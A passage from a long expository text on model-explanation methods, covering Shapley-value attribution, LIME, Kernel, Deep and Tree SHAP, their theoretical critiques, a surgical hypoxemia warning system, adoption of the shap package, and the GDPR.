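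Integrated gradients gave the controls (2/3, 1/3). Both calculations go from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), but integrated gradients raises the controls together, while each order in the Shapley value moves one control to its final value before moving the other. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) connect the two methods by dividing each control's movement into $m$ equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and adding up the shares of each control's steps. As $m$ grows, a random order of steps stays closer to the straight line that integrated gradients follows, and the result approaches integrated gradients. For the lamp, two steps per control happen to give exactly (2/3, 1/3), and three give (0.675, 0.325).

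Sundararajan and Najmi also proved that each method is the only one that meets a particular set of requirements, and the two sets differ in one item. Integrated gradients satisfy proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the feature values. The lamp is a function of this kind, and its settings are in the ratio 2 to 1, so its attributions are too. The Shapley value with a single baseline instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution.

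### Uses before SHAP

Statisticians divided credit this way long before anyone explained neural networks, to measure how much each predictor in a regression mattered when the predictors were correlated. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace the idea to William Kruskal in 1987 and to Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin in 2001. By their account, these statisticians divided up R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression accounts for. R² describes a model over all its data, but *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* presents Lipovetsky and Conklin's method as one that can also explain a single prediction. The method retrains the regression on every subset of predictors and compares the outputs, which takes 1,024 regressions for ten predictors.

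Štrumbelj and Kononenko also retrained their classifiers at first, in a 2009 paper with Marko Robnik-Šikonja. They were trying to fix occlusion's failure when both lamp controls are at 1. Their example was the expression "1 OR 1", where hiding either value alone changes nothing. If both values are unknown, the chance of a 1 is 3/4. The Shapley value splits the remaining 1/4 equally between the two features, giving each 1/8.

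Their 2010 method avoids retraining by sampling. To estimate the contribution of one feature:

1. Put all the features in a random order and draw a random input.
2. Build a hybrid input. Features that come earlier in the order keep their real values, and later ones take the random values.
3. Run the model on the hybrid twice, once with the real value of the feature in question and once with its random value.
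4. Record the difference between the two outputs, repeat many times and average.

In the worst case, it takes about 65,000 samples per feature to get 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, however many features there are. About a thousand samples usually gave a reasonably small error. On a laptop, most explanations took less than a minute. The exception was a set of heart-rhythm records with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of one model took more than an hour.

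The pair published another version in 2014, which Lundberg and Lee describe as filling in missing features with values from the training data. In 2016 Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick independently developed almost the same sampling method as part of a broader framework called quantitative input influence.

None of this work became a standard tool, and the reasons are partly guesswork. Speed must have mattered, since a method that needs an hour for 279 features is too slow for photographs, but it can't be the whole reason, because the 2010 method was almost instant on small tables. Software probably mattered more. Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe a plain Java program that used classifiers from Weka, a machine-learning package, while Lundberg and Lee released SHAP as a Python package. The earlier papers were also scattered across fields, with Lipovetsky and Conklin publishing in a journal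 of business statistics, Štrumbelj and Kononenko in machine-learning and data-mining journals, and Datta and colleagues at a computer-security conference.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin took a different approach in 2016 with LIME. A complicated model may behave almost linearly near one input, so they fitted a small linear model there and used its coefficients as the explanation. LIME also needs only the model's outputs:

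1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many variants by removing parts at random. LIME deletes a removed word and replaces a removed patch with the average of the pixels around it.
3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, with a penalty that keeps it simple.

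Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME with people. In an experiment described in *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had to pick the better of two text classifiers from explanations alone. The workers were not experts in the subject of the texts, so the experiment tested whether ordinary people could use the explanations.

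The result depends on the weights in step 4. The lamp has only four variants, with outputs of 0, 1, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the weight halves with each control that is off, and leave out the penalty. The best linear fit is then

$$0.22 + 0.67\,z_1 + 0.17\,z_2,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if control $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. With equal weights the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25 and the constant is 0.125. In both cases the fitted brightness with both controls on is a little above 1, the true value, because a linear function can't pass through all four points.

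### What Lundberg and Lee added

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's linear model has the same form as many other explanations:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. They fitted six methods into this form: LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP, Lipovetsky and Conklin's regression method, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method and quantitative input influence. They included LRP because of its equivalence to DeepLIFT with a zero reference, which holds only for its simplest rules.

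They then asked for three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** this is completeness with $\phi_0$ as the baseline output, so $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

Their theorem states that only the Shapley values have all three properties, so any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency. LIME's fit to the lamp violates local accuracy. The theorem gave researchers a reason to prefer one method among many, but its proof contains a mistake. Lundberg and Lee adapted an earlier result by the economist Peyton Young and dropped his symmetry requirement as redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that the theorem needs it. A rule that adds the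 features in one fixed order also has the three properties, and for the lamp it gives (1, 0) if $x_1$ goes first. The theorem is correct if symmetry is also required.

### Kernel SHAP

SHAP values are the Shapley values for a particular value function, the average output of the model over all inputs that share the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

These averages are hard to compute because a data set may contain few or no other cases with the same known values. Lundberg and Lee therefore used a simpler average, sampling the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones.

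Kernel SHAP estimates the values by fitting LIME's linear model with a different weight for each set of known features. For a set of size $|z|$, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M - |z|)}.$$

With four features, a set of one or three known features has a weight of 1/4 and a set of two has 1/8. LIME gives more weight to variants close to the original, but here nearly empty sets have the same weight as nearly full ones. For the empty set and the full set, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the linear model must match the output exactly. In the lamp example, this gives $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$. The two remaining sets have equal weight, and the best fit to their outputs of 1 and 0.5 is (0.75, 0.25), the Shapley value.

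Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and Ancona and colleagues put the limit for exact calculation at 20 to 25 features. With more, Kernel SHAP samples:

1. Choose background data, a set of reference inputs.
2. Draw sets of known features at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe this step.
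3. For each set, keep the known features and fill in the others from each background input in turn. Run the model on all these hybrids and average the outputs to get $v(S)$.
4. Fit the linear model by least squares, subject to the two exact constraints. The sampling has already taken account of the weights.

The method runs the model once for each pairing of a set with a background input. All the attributions come from one regression, whereas the 2010 method sampled separately for each feature. The regression was not entirely new. Economists had published an equivalent formula in 1988, which Lundberg and Lee discovered while writing their paper.

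### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee also proposed Deep SHAP, a faster approximation for neural networks. It computes Shapley values for each small component of the network, such as a single nonlinear function or a pooling step, and divides them by the component's change in input to get multipliers like DeepLIFT's. It then combines the multipliers from the output back to the input, as in the chain rule. They also found a way to compute Shapley values for max-pooling, which had been awkward for DeepLIFT, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of exponentially.

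As Ancona and colleagues point out, the chain rule doesn't hold for Shapley values in general. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros. The Shapley value of each feature is 1/3. If a network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). If the network starts with $x_2$ and $x_3$, it gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The axioms that justify the Shapley value therefore don't prevent Deep SHAP's attributions from depending on how the network computes the function, the fault that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had criticized in DeepLIFT.

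### The experiments and the user study

Lundberg and Lee first compared Kernel SHAP with Shapley sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP reached the same accuracy as Shapley sampling with fewer runs of the model, especially with a penalty that favors attributions of zero. Ancona and colleagues note that this penalty also biases the estimates. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

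In a second test, they used a network for handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, they removed the 20% of pixels that each method chose. Across 20 images, methods closer to the Shapley value did better than the original DeepLIFT. Kernel SHAP and LIME each needed 50,000 samples, which shows that these methods take a lot of computation even for small images.

The user study asked people on Mechanical Turk to divide credit in two short stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 with a fever or a cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and 30 people divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the other, three men together earned \$1 for each question that the best scorer among them answered correctly. They had 5, 4 and 0 right answers, and 52 people divided the \$5 among them. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and \$3, \$2 and \$0 for the men. Lundberg and Lee report that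 the most common human answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

This was the most direct evidence that SHAP matched intuition, and it is fairly weak. The stories had two or three inputs, and Lundberg and Lee reported the most common answer but not how much the answers varied. They also asked people to assign credit among contributors, which is the task the Shapley value was designed for and differs from that of a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction.

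### Two ways to leave a feature out

The main theoretical objection to SHAP concerns the value function. Janzing and colleagues illustrate it with a model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, whose output does not depend on $x_2$. In the data, $x_1$ is a fair coin flip and $x_2$ is an exact copy of it. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, compared with an average of 0.5.

If only $x_2 = 1$ is known, there are two reasonable ways to fill in $x_1$. The interventional value function draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, as another coin flip, so the expected output stays at 0.5. The conditional value function sets $x_1 = 1$, because $x_2 = 1$ implies it, so the expected output is 1.

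| Known features | Interventional $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attributions** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

Both results are Shapley values and satisfy Shapley's axioms, but the axioms apply to $v$, not to the model $f$. Under the conditional value function, $x_2$ does contribute to $v$, so the dummy axiom doesn't require its share to be zero.

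Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is correct. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real things they describe, so an attribution should measure what happens to the output when some inputs are set to given values and the rest vary as usual. Setting $x_2$ does not change this model's output. On this view, Kernel SHAP's shortcut of drawing missing features independently is the proper definition, and the conditional average in SHAP's theory is wrong. Janzing and colleagues worried that others would try to improve SHAP by estimating that average more accurately.

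They supported the argument by testing linear models in simulations and on smartphone sensor data, where the interventional values had smaller errors. But they defined a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what the interventional version computes for a linear model. The experiment therefore shows how much the two definitions differ in practice, but not which one is right.

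Sundararajan and Najmi also object to the conditional version. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only 3 of the 10 features, yet the conditional version gave nonzero attributions to the other 7. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all 10 features got identical attributions. The noise had made every value unique, so knowing any one feature was enough to identify the patient, and whichever feature came first in the order got all the credit. Smoothing the data reduces the problem, but then the result depends on the amount of smoothing.

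They recommend a single explicit baseline, as in the lamp example. Someone explaining a refused loan could choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets an attribution of zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline and the reader has to understand it.

Kumar and colleagues criticize both versions. The interventional version runs the model on inputs that may be impossible. If a third feature is the product of the first two, drawing it independently creates combinations absent from the training data, and the model's outputs for them still affect the explanation. The conditional version avoids such inputs but needs a model of how all the features are related. Its results also depend on which columns count as players. Suppose the lamp's second setting is recorded twice, so that knowing either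 copy means knowing both. The first control's share falls from 0.75 to 0.67, and the two copies together get 0.33 instead of 0.25, although the lamp is the same.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, replied within months in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argue that each version suits a different purpose. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model does, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's action wants to understand the cells rather than one particular model, so the explanation should be true to the data.

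They tested this on two data sets. For loans from LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's features and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain to happen, because for their linear model the interventional ranking puts first the features whose replacement changes the prediction most. The second test, on genes, is more informative. They took real gene measurements from leukemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. However, training a model to spread its weights over correlated genes also spread the interventional credit, so a biologist could change the model instead of the value function.

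Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four models on data from 1,500 people to recognize who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked some features very differently from one model to the next. Body mass index came last in two models, third in another and seventh in the fourth. An applied researcher who takes one of these rankings as a fact about heart disease is mistaking an explanation of the model for an explanation of the data.

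Another approach uses causal knowledge. In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), Frye, Feige and Rowat keep the conditional version but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ is the cause of its copy, it always joins first, and the attributions are (0.5, 0). The method gives up symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues object that its results depend heavily on how much the user knows about the causes. The choice between versions remains open, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still sets out both and notes that they have different properties.

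### Interactions and advice

Some objections apply with any value function. Kumar and colleagues question additivity, which makes the Shapley value unique but has little meaning for models that aren't sums. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, its expected output is zero unless every feature is known, so all the features get equal shares. For two features with values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, so the shares don't reflect the difference between the values.

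They also warn against using Shapley values as advice. Suppose a score is $2 - (x - 1)^2$ and $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0, and a person with $x = 1$ scores 2, so $x$ gets an attribution of +2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the score further, but 2 is already the maximum. A Shapley value describes how an input contributed to the current output, not how changing that input would affect it.

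### Logical relevance

A sharper attack came from logic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Their example uses three yes/no features:

$$f = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_3).$$

A model with three binary inputs outputs $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are enough to guarantee it. No minimal set of features that guarantees this output contains $x_3$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. Yet if all input combinations are equally likely, the exact Shapley values are −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, so $x_3$ gets a nonzero value. Huang and Marques-Silva found worse cases by computer search, including relevant features with a value of zero and irrelevant features that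 ranked above relevant ones. They also compared the SHAP software's results with exact Shapley values and found that even the order of the features almost never matched.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, present this as a deeper problem than earlier critics found, arguing that those critics examined only tools that approximate Shapley values. This is a little unfair to Kumar and colleagues, whose example of multiplied features uses exact values. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), was submitted unsuccessfully to NeurIPS, the conference that had published SHAP, and it directs readers to the public reviews.

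One reply is that relevance and attribution may measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that it is hard to see what the numbers could then mean without misleading people, and points to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's promise that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. The disagreement is about what counts as influence. At (1, 0, 1), changing $x_3$ has no effect as long as $x_1$ is known. But the Shapley value also averages over cases where $x_1$ is unknown, and in those cases $x_3 = 1$ makes an output of 1 more likely. The +1/8 correctly reflects that average, but it is not evidence that the model used $x_3$ for this input, although many users probably read it that way.

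### How the columns are encoded

A SHAP explanation can change with how a feature is represented, even when the model and the value function stay fixed. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested this on US census data from Virginia, predicting whether 46,144 people earned more than \$50,000 and whether 25,524 people had public health insurance. They grouped ages into ranges without changing the trained classifier. For one person in the income data, replacing the exact age with the median of one of 12 ranges moved age from the most important feature to the fifth, while the prediction stayed the same. In some cases age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero.

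The effect arises partly because SHAP measures how far a value moves the prediction from the average, and an age of 30 may be unusual in a data set where "under 50" is typical. In an audit, a lender accused of age discrimination could try several groupings and show the regulator the one in which age looks least important. Hwang and colleagues built an automatic search for such groupings. The ones it found usually hid age better than ranges of equal width did, while keeping the explanation consistent with the prediction. Grouping ages is routine in data preparation, so an auditor who sees only the final chart would have little reason to suspect it.

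## Tree SHAP and the spread through tabular data

Tree SHAP computes SHAP values for models built from decision trees. Kernel SHAP can explain these models too, but its random sampling is slow and makes the attributions vary from run to run. Tree SHAP works directly from the structure of the trees, so it needs no sampling and much less computation.

### Tables and trees

Much applied research outside vision and language uses tabular data. A decision tree passes each row of a table through a series of splits, such as whether blood pressure is above 140, until the row reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Single trees are usually not very accurate, so researchers combine hundreds or thousands of them into an ensemble. A random forest averages trees trained on random parts of the data. Gradient boosting, implemented in popular packages such as XGBoost and LightGBM, adds trees one at a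 time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Gradient-based attribution methods can't explain either kind of ensemble.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) compared boosted trees with linear models and neural networks on three tabular medical datasets. The models predicted deaths among 14,407 people, the progression of kidney disease over 10,745 visits, and the length of 147,000 hospital procedures. Boosted trees were the most accurate on all three. The team did not test neural networks thoroughly, and tuned the mortality network by hand because training took hours. But trees were still the usual choice in at least one field years later. In *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball*, Jafari, Mobini Dehkordi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 57 studies that predicted the success of startup companies, and found that 72% used tree-based models and 35% used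 deep learning.

A linear model would be easier to interpret, but it can mislead when the real relationship is curved. Lundberg and colleagues simulated a risk that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, the linear model put more weight on irrelevant columns, while the boosted trees kept to the two relevant ones.

### Older importance scores

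Before SHAP, people who used tree ensembles mostly relied on scores that describe a whole model. Gain adds up how much the splits on a feature reduced the model's error during training. It dates from 1984, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) noted in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* that XGBoost, scikit-learn and R's gbm package all reported it by default. Split count is the number of times the trees split on a feature. Permutation importance is the rise in error from shuffling one column of the table.

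None of these scores explains a single prediction. In a 2014 blog post, Ando Saabas proposed a method that does. It follows a case down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature used at that split. This is the Shapley calculation for a single ordering of the features, the order in which the tree splits on them.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used two small trees to show that most of these scores can be misleading. The first tree gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else. It splits on fever and then on cough. The second adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, so cough matters more, and it splits on cough first. A quarter of the patients fall in each of a tree's four leaves. The scores then work out as follows:

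| Score | First tree: fever, cough | Second tree: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (drop in mean squared error) | 400, 800 | 800, 625 |
| Split count | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Permutation (rise in mean squared error) | 1,600, 1,600 | 1,600, 2,050 |
| Average size of SHAP values | 20, 20 | 20, 25 |
| Saabas, for a patient with both symptoms | 20, 40 | 40, 25 |
| SHAP, for the same patient | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |

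Cough has a larger effect in the second tree, yet its gain, split count and Saabas value all fall. These scores depend on a feature's position in the tree, and cough moved from the lower splits to the top one. Permutation importance and SHAP both rise for cough, so a user who wanted only a ranking for the whole model could already rely on permutation importance instead of gain.

### How Tree SHAP works

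Tree SHAP has to estimate the model's output when some features are unknown. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the case. At a split on an unknown feature, it averages the outputs of both branches, weighted by the share of training cases that went down each. In the first tree, this gives 20 with nothing known, 40 with only fever or only cough known, and 80 with both known. Fever adds 20 if it becomes known first and 40 if it becomes known second, for an average of 30.

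Applying this rule to every set of features takes a number of steps that doubles with each extra feature. Tree SHAP avoids this by working on one leaf at a time, since only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it. For each of those features it stores two numbers:

- $o_i$ is 1 if the case's own value of feature $i$ leads toward the leaf, and 0 if it leads away.
- $z_i$ is the share of training cases that go toward the leaf at the split on feature $i$. If the path splits on the feature more than once, the shares multiply.

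A leaf with value $u$ then adds the following amount to the attribution of feature $i$:

$$u\,(o_i - z_i) \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \notin S} z_j,$$

where $P$ is the set of $d$ features on the path, and the last product covers the features in $P$ other than $i$ that are outside $S$. The Shapley weight depends only on the size of $S$, so the algorithm keeps one running total per size instead of one per set. A path with 10 features has 1,024 sets but only 11 sizes. The procedure is:

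1. Start at the root with an empty list of features.
2. At each split, go down both branches. On each one, add the feature to the list with its two numbers and update the running totals.
3. If the feature is already on the list, undo its earlier entry and combine the old numbers with the new ones.
4. At a leaf, take each feature out of the totals in turn to get the sum in the formula, and add the result to that feature's attribution.
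5. Do the same for every tree and add up the attributions.

In the first tree, only the leaf with value 80 contributes. For a patient with both symptoms, both features have $o = 1$ and $z = 1/2$. The sum for fever has two terms, one with cough unknown and one with cough known, and equals $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$. The attribution to fever is $80 \cdot (1 - \tfrac12) \cdot \tfrac34 = 30$, as before.

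For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, and a table with $M$ features, Tree SHAP reduces the number of steps from the order of $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$. With 100 features and trees of depth 10, this replaces the factor $2^M$, about $10^{30}$, with a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of this size, with 1,000 trees, in 0.08 seconds.

The same algorithm can separate interactions from the effects of single features. For each pair of features, it computes one feature's attribution twice, first treating the other feature as known and then as unknown, and the difference gives the interaction. In the first tree, fever and cough each have an effect of 20 alone, and the remaining 20 of the 60-point rise comes from their combination. SHAP values split that 20 equally between the two features.

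### Path-dependent and interventional versions

The version just described is called path-dependent, because it fills in unknown features from the training cases on each path. It calculates exact Shapley values for that rule, but the rule only approximates the conditional average in SHAP's definition. The interventional version instead draws the unknown features from background data, independently of the known ones.

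The difference shows up when features are correlated. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have a fever and 50 have a cough, and that 40 have both. The risk is still 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for the rest. For a patient with both, the versions give:

| Version | Nothing known | Fever known | Cough known | Both known | Attributions (fever, cough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on fever first | 32 | 64 | 40 | 80 | (36, 12) |
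| Path-dependent, tree splits on cough first | 32 | 40 | 64 | 80 | (12, 36) |
| Interventional | 32 | 40 | 40 | 80 | (24, 24) |
| Exact conditional average | 32 | 64 | 64 | 80 | (24, 24) |

The two trees give every patient the same risk, but the path-dependent attributions give more credit to whichever feature the tree splits on first. When only cough is known, the tree that starts with fever still sends half the weight down each branch at its first split, although 80% of patients with a cough have a fever. As with DeepLIFT, the attributions depend on how the model computes its output. The effect may partly average out in a large ensemble whose trees split in different orders.

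The interventional algorithm compares the case with one background case at a time. At each split, it follows a single branch if both cases would take it; otherwise it follows both branches and keeps track of which features came from which case. This takes on the order of $TRL$ steps for $R$ background cases. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background cases in *Explainable AI for Trees*.

This version can also explain a model's error instead of its output, which is useful for finding faults in the data. The team tested this on the model that predicted the length of hospital procedures by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the error attributed to room 6 changed clearly when the swap began. The team also used the method to find a temporary fault in the hospital's record system that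 nobody had noticed.

### Warnings of low blood oxygen

In an early medical application of SHAP, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) built Prescience, a system that warns of hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen. They describe it in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*. According to the University of Washington (2018), the anesthesiologists they consulted at the start said they were "not really satisfied with just a prediction" and wanted to know why.

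The team used records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals to train and test boosted trees. One model predicted before surgery whether hypoxemia would occur at any point, and another predicted during surgery whether it would occur in the next five minutes. Prescience displayed each explanation as factors that multiply the odds. In one example, a normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75, low breathing volume by 1.4, high body mass index by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2, so the odds were 2.4 times the usual.

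Five anesthesiologists then estimated the risk of hypoxemia in recorded cases, 198 before surgery and 523 during it. Each had help from Prescience on about half the cases. The team measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with hypoxemia gets a higher risk estimate than one without; guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Anesthesiologists alone | With Prescience | Prescience alone |
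|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors did better with Prescience, but the study can't show that the explanations helped, because no group saw the predictions without them. The doctors might have improved just by copying the risk score. When they departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The university's news release reported improvements of 16 and 12 percent. These figures match the AUC gains of 0.16 and 0.12 and do not mean that doctors foresaw 16 percent more cases.

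The estimate that Prescience could help anesthesiologists anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States is also uncertain. It extrapolates from recorded cases and assumes that doctors now anticipate 15% of episodes. At the time of the release, the system was not ready for operating rooms.

Prescience estimated Shapley values by sampling rather than with Tree SHAP, using 20 typical patients as background data. Each explanation took less than five seconds, which was fast enough for one patient at a time.

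### Downloads and use

SHAP's Python package, *shap*, is downloaded millions of times a month. In spring 2025, ClickHouse's page for the package showed 7.5 million downloads in a month and 301 million in total. In mid-May 2026, a leaderboard of Python packages listed it with 12,311,483 downloads in 30 days and 25,076 stars, which are bookmarks users leave on the code-sharing site GitHub.

These counts do not measure the number of users. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap* warns that downloads may include automated installs and mirror sites, which copy the whole package index. The counts also leave out people who run Tree SHAP inside XGBoost or LightGBM. Stars are harder to inflate by accident, but they show interest rather than use.

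Reviews of particular fields are better evidence. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) describes SHAP as the field's dominant explanation method, although most models that predict delirium come with no explanation, and hospitals have adopted few prediction models of any kind. Researchers who study startups have only partly switched from the older scores to SHAP. Jafari and colleagues list three studies that used SHAP to find the most influential predictors, alongside others from as late as 2024 that used split-based or other built-in importance scores.

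### Speed, packages and plots

Speed mattered most to people who wanted to explain a whole data set. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, for the kidney data, sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute reliable attributions and more than three years to compute interactions. Tree SHAP made both calculations practical on an ordinary computer. Because its results were exact, users also didn't have to check whether they had drawn enough samples.

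The team reported that Tree SHAP performed best overall on 21 measures of explanation quality. But they had designed the measures, and some tested for properties, such as consistency, that Tree SHAP has by construction. These results are therefore weaker evidence of Tree SHAP's quality than the timings are of its speed.

Tree SHAP also reached users through software they already had. Lundberg and Lee posted the algorithm in June 2017, a month after SHAP itself, although it is usually dated to February 2018. When they posted it, they had already added it to a version of XGBoost. LightGBM added SHAP on August 14, 2017, according to Microsoft's change log. Users of either package could then get attributions for their models by changing one option in the prediction command. In early instructions for SHAP, users computed the attributions in XGBoost and used the SHAP package only to plot them.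 An R package for plotting SHAP values from XGBoost followed in July 2019, according to R-universe. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's earlier method had no comparable route to users, so the timing is consistent with packaging having helped SHAP spread, but it can't separate that effect from the effect of Tree SHAP's speed.

A SHAP summary plot shows how a feature's effect varies from person to person, whereas a gain chart has only one bar per feature. Each feature gets a row with one dot per person, placed by SHAP value and colored by the feature's value. Lundberg and colleagues drew one for 9,932 people in a US health survey, using up to 20 years of follow-up data on deaths. Age had the largest overall effect on the predicted risk of death. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect for only a minority of people, which a single average would have hidden.

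A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the same data, high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. A partial dependence plot, the older alternative, hides this difference because it averages over everyone and draws a single line.

The plots probably explain much of SHAP's appeal as a replacement for gain, since the startup studies also used SHAP to rank features over a whole data set. But no experiment has compared adoption with and without the plots. There is even less evidence that tutorials helped SHAP spread. SHAP's *Census income classification with LightGBM* provides a complete, downloadable example and notes that users don't need to supply background data. It shows how easy the method was to start using, but not how many people learned it from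 tutorials.

### Laws and research funding

People often cite the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as a reason to explain predictions. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and where it allows such decisions, it gives people the right to contest them. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, so lawyers disagree about whether it is binding. The law took effect in May 2018, when SHAP was spreading, but it doesn't name any method or specify what an explanation should contain.

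In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts SHAP charts and other explanations of an automated credit decision, and asked whether they were adequate. They collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and the team could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The sample was small, but the results do not support the idea that companies could satisfy the law just by using SHAP.

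US lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. SHAP suits this task because it produces a ranked list of features for each applicant. The rule may have encouraged lenders to adopt SHAP, but it was already 40 years old, so it can't explain why SHAP spread when it did.

Research funding may also have influenced this work. DARPA, the US defense research agency, announced a program on explainable AI in 2016, which brought money and attention to the field. Any effect on Tree SHAP and Prescience was probably indirect, since DARPA does not appear among the funders of either project. *Explainable AI for Trees* credits the National Science Foundation, the American Cancer Society and the National Institutes of Health, and the university lists the National Science Foundation and a local grant for Prescience.

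Legal pressure also gives companies a reason to make their explanations look good. Hwang and colleagues showed that regrouping ages can hide the importance of age without changing the model. A company can also build a discriminatory model that looks fair when explained by methods that perturb its inputs. Auditors therefore need to test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates for similar applicants from different groups.

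## Tests of whether attributions reflect the model

Readers of an attribution assume that it depends on the model it is meant to explain. From 2017 on, researchers tested this assumption by changing the weights, the training labels or the input, and found that the attributions from several popular methods did not respond as they should.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others trained.

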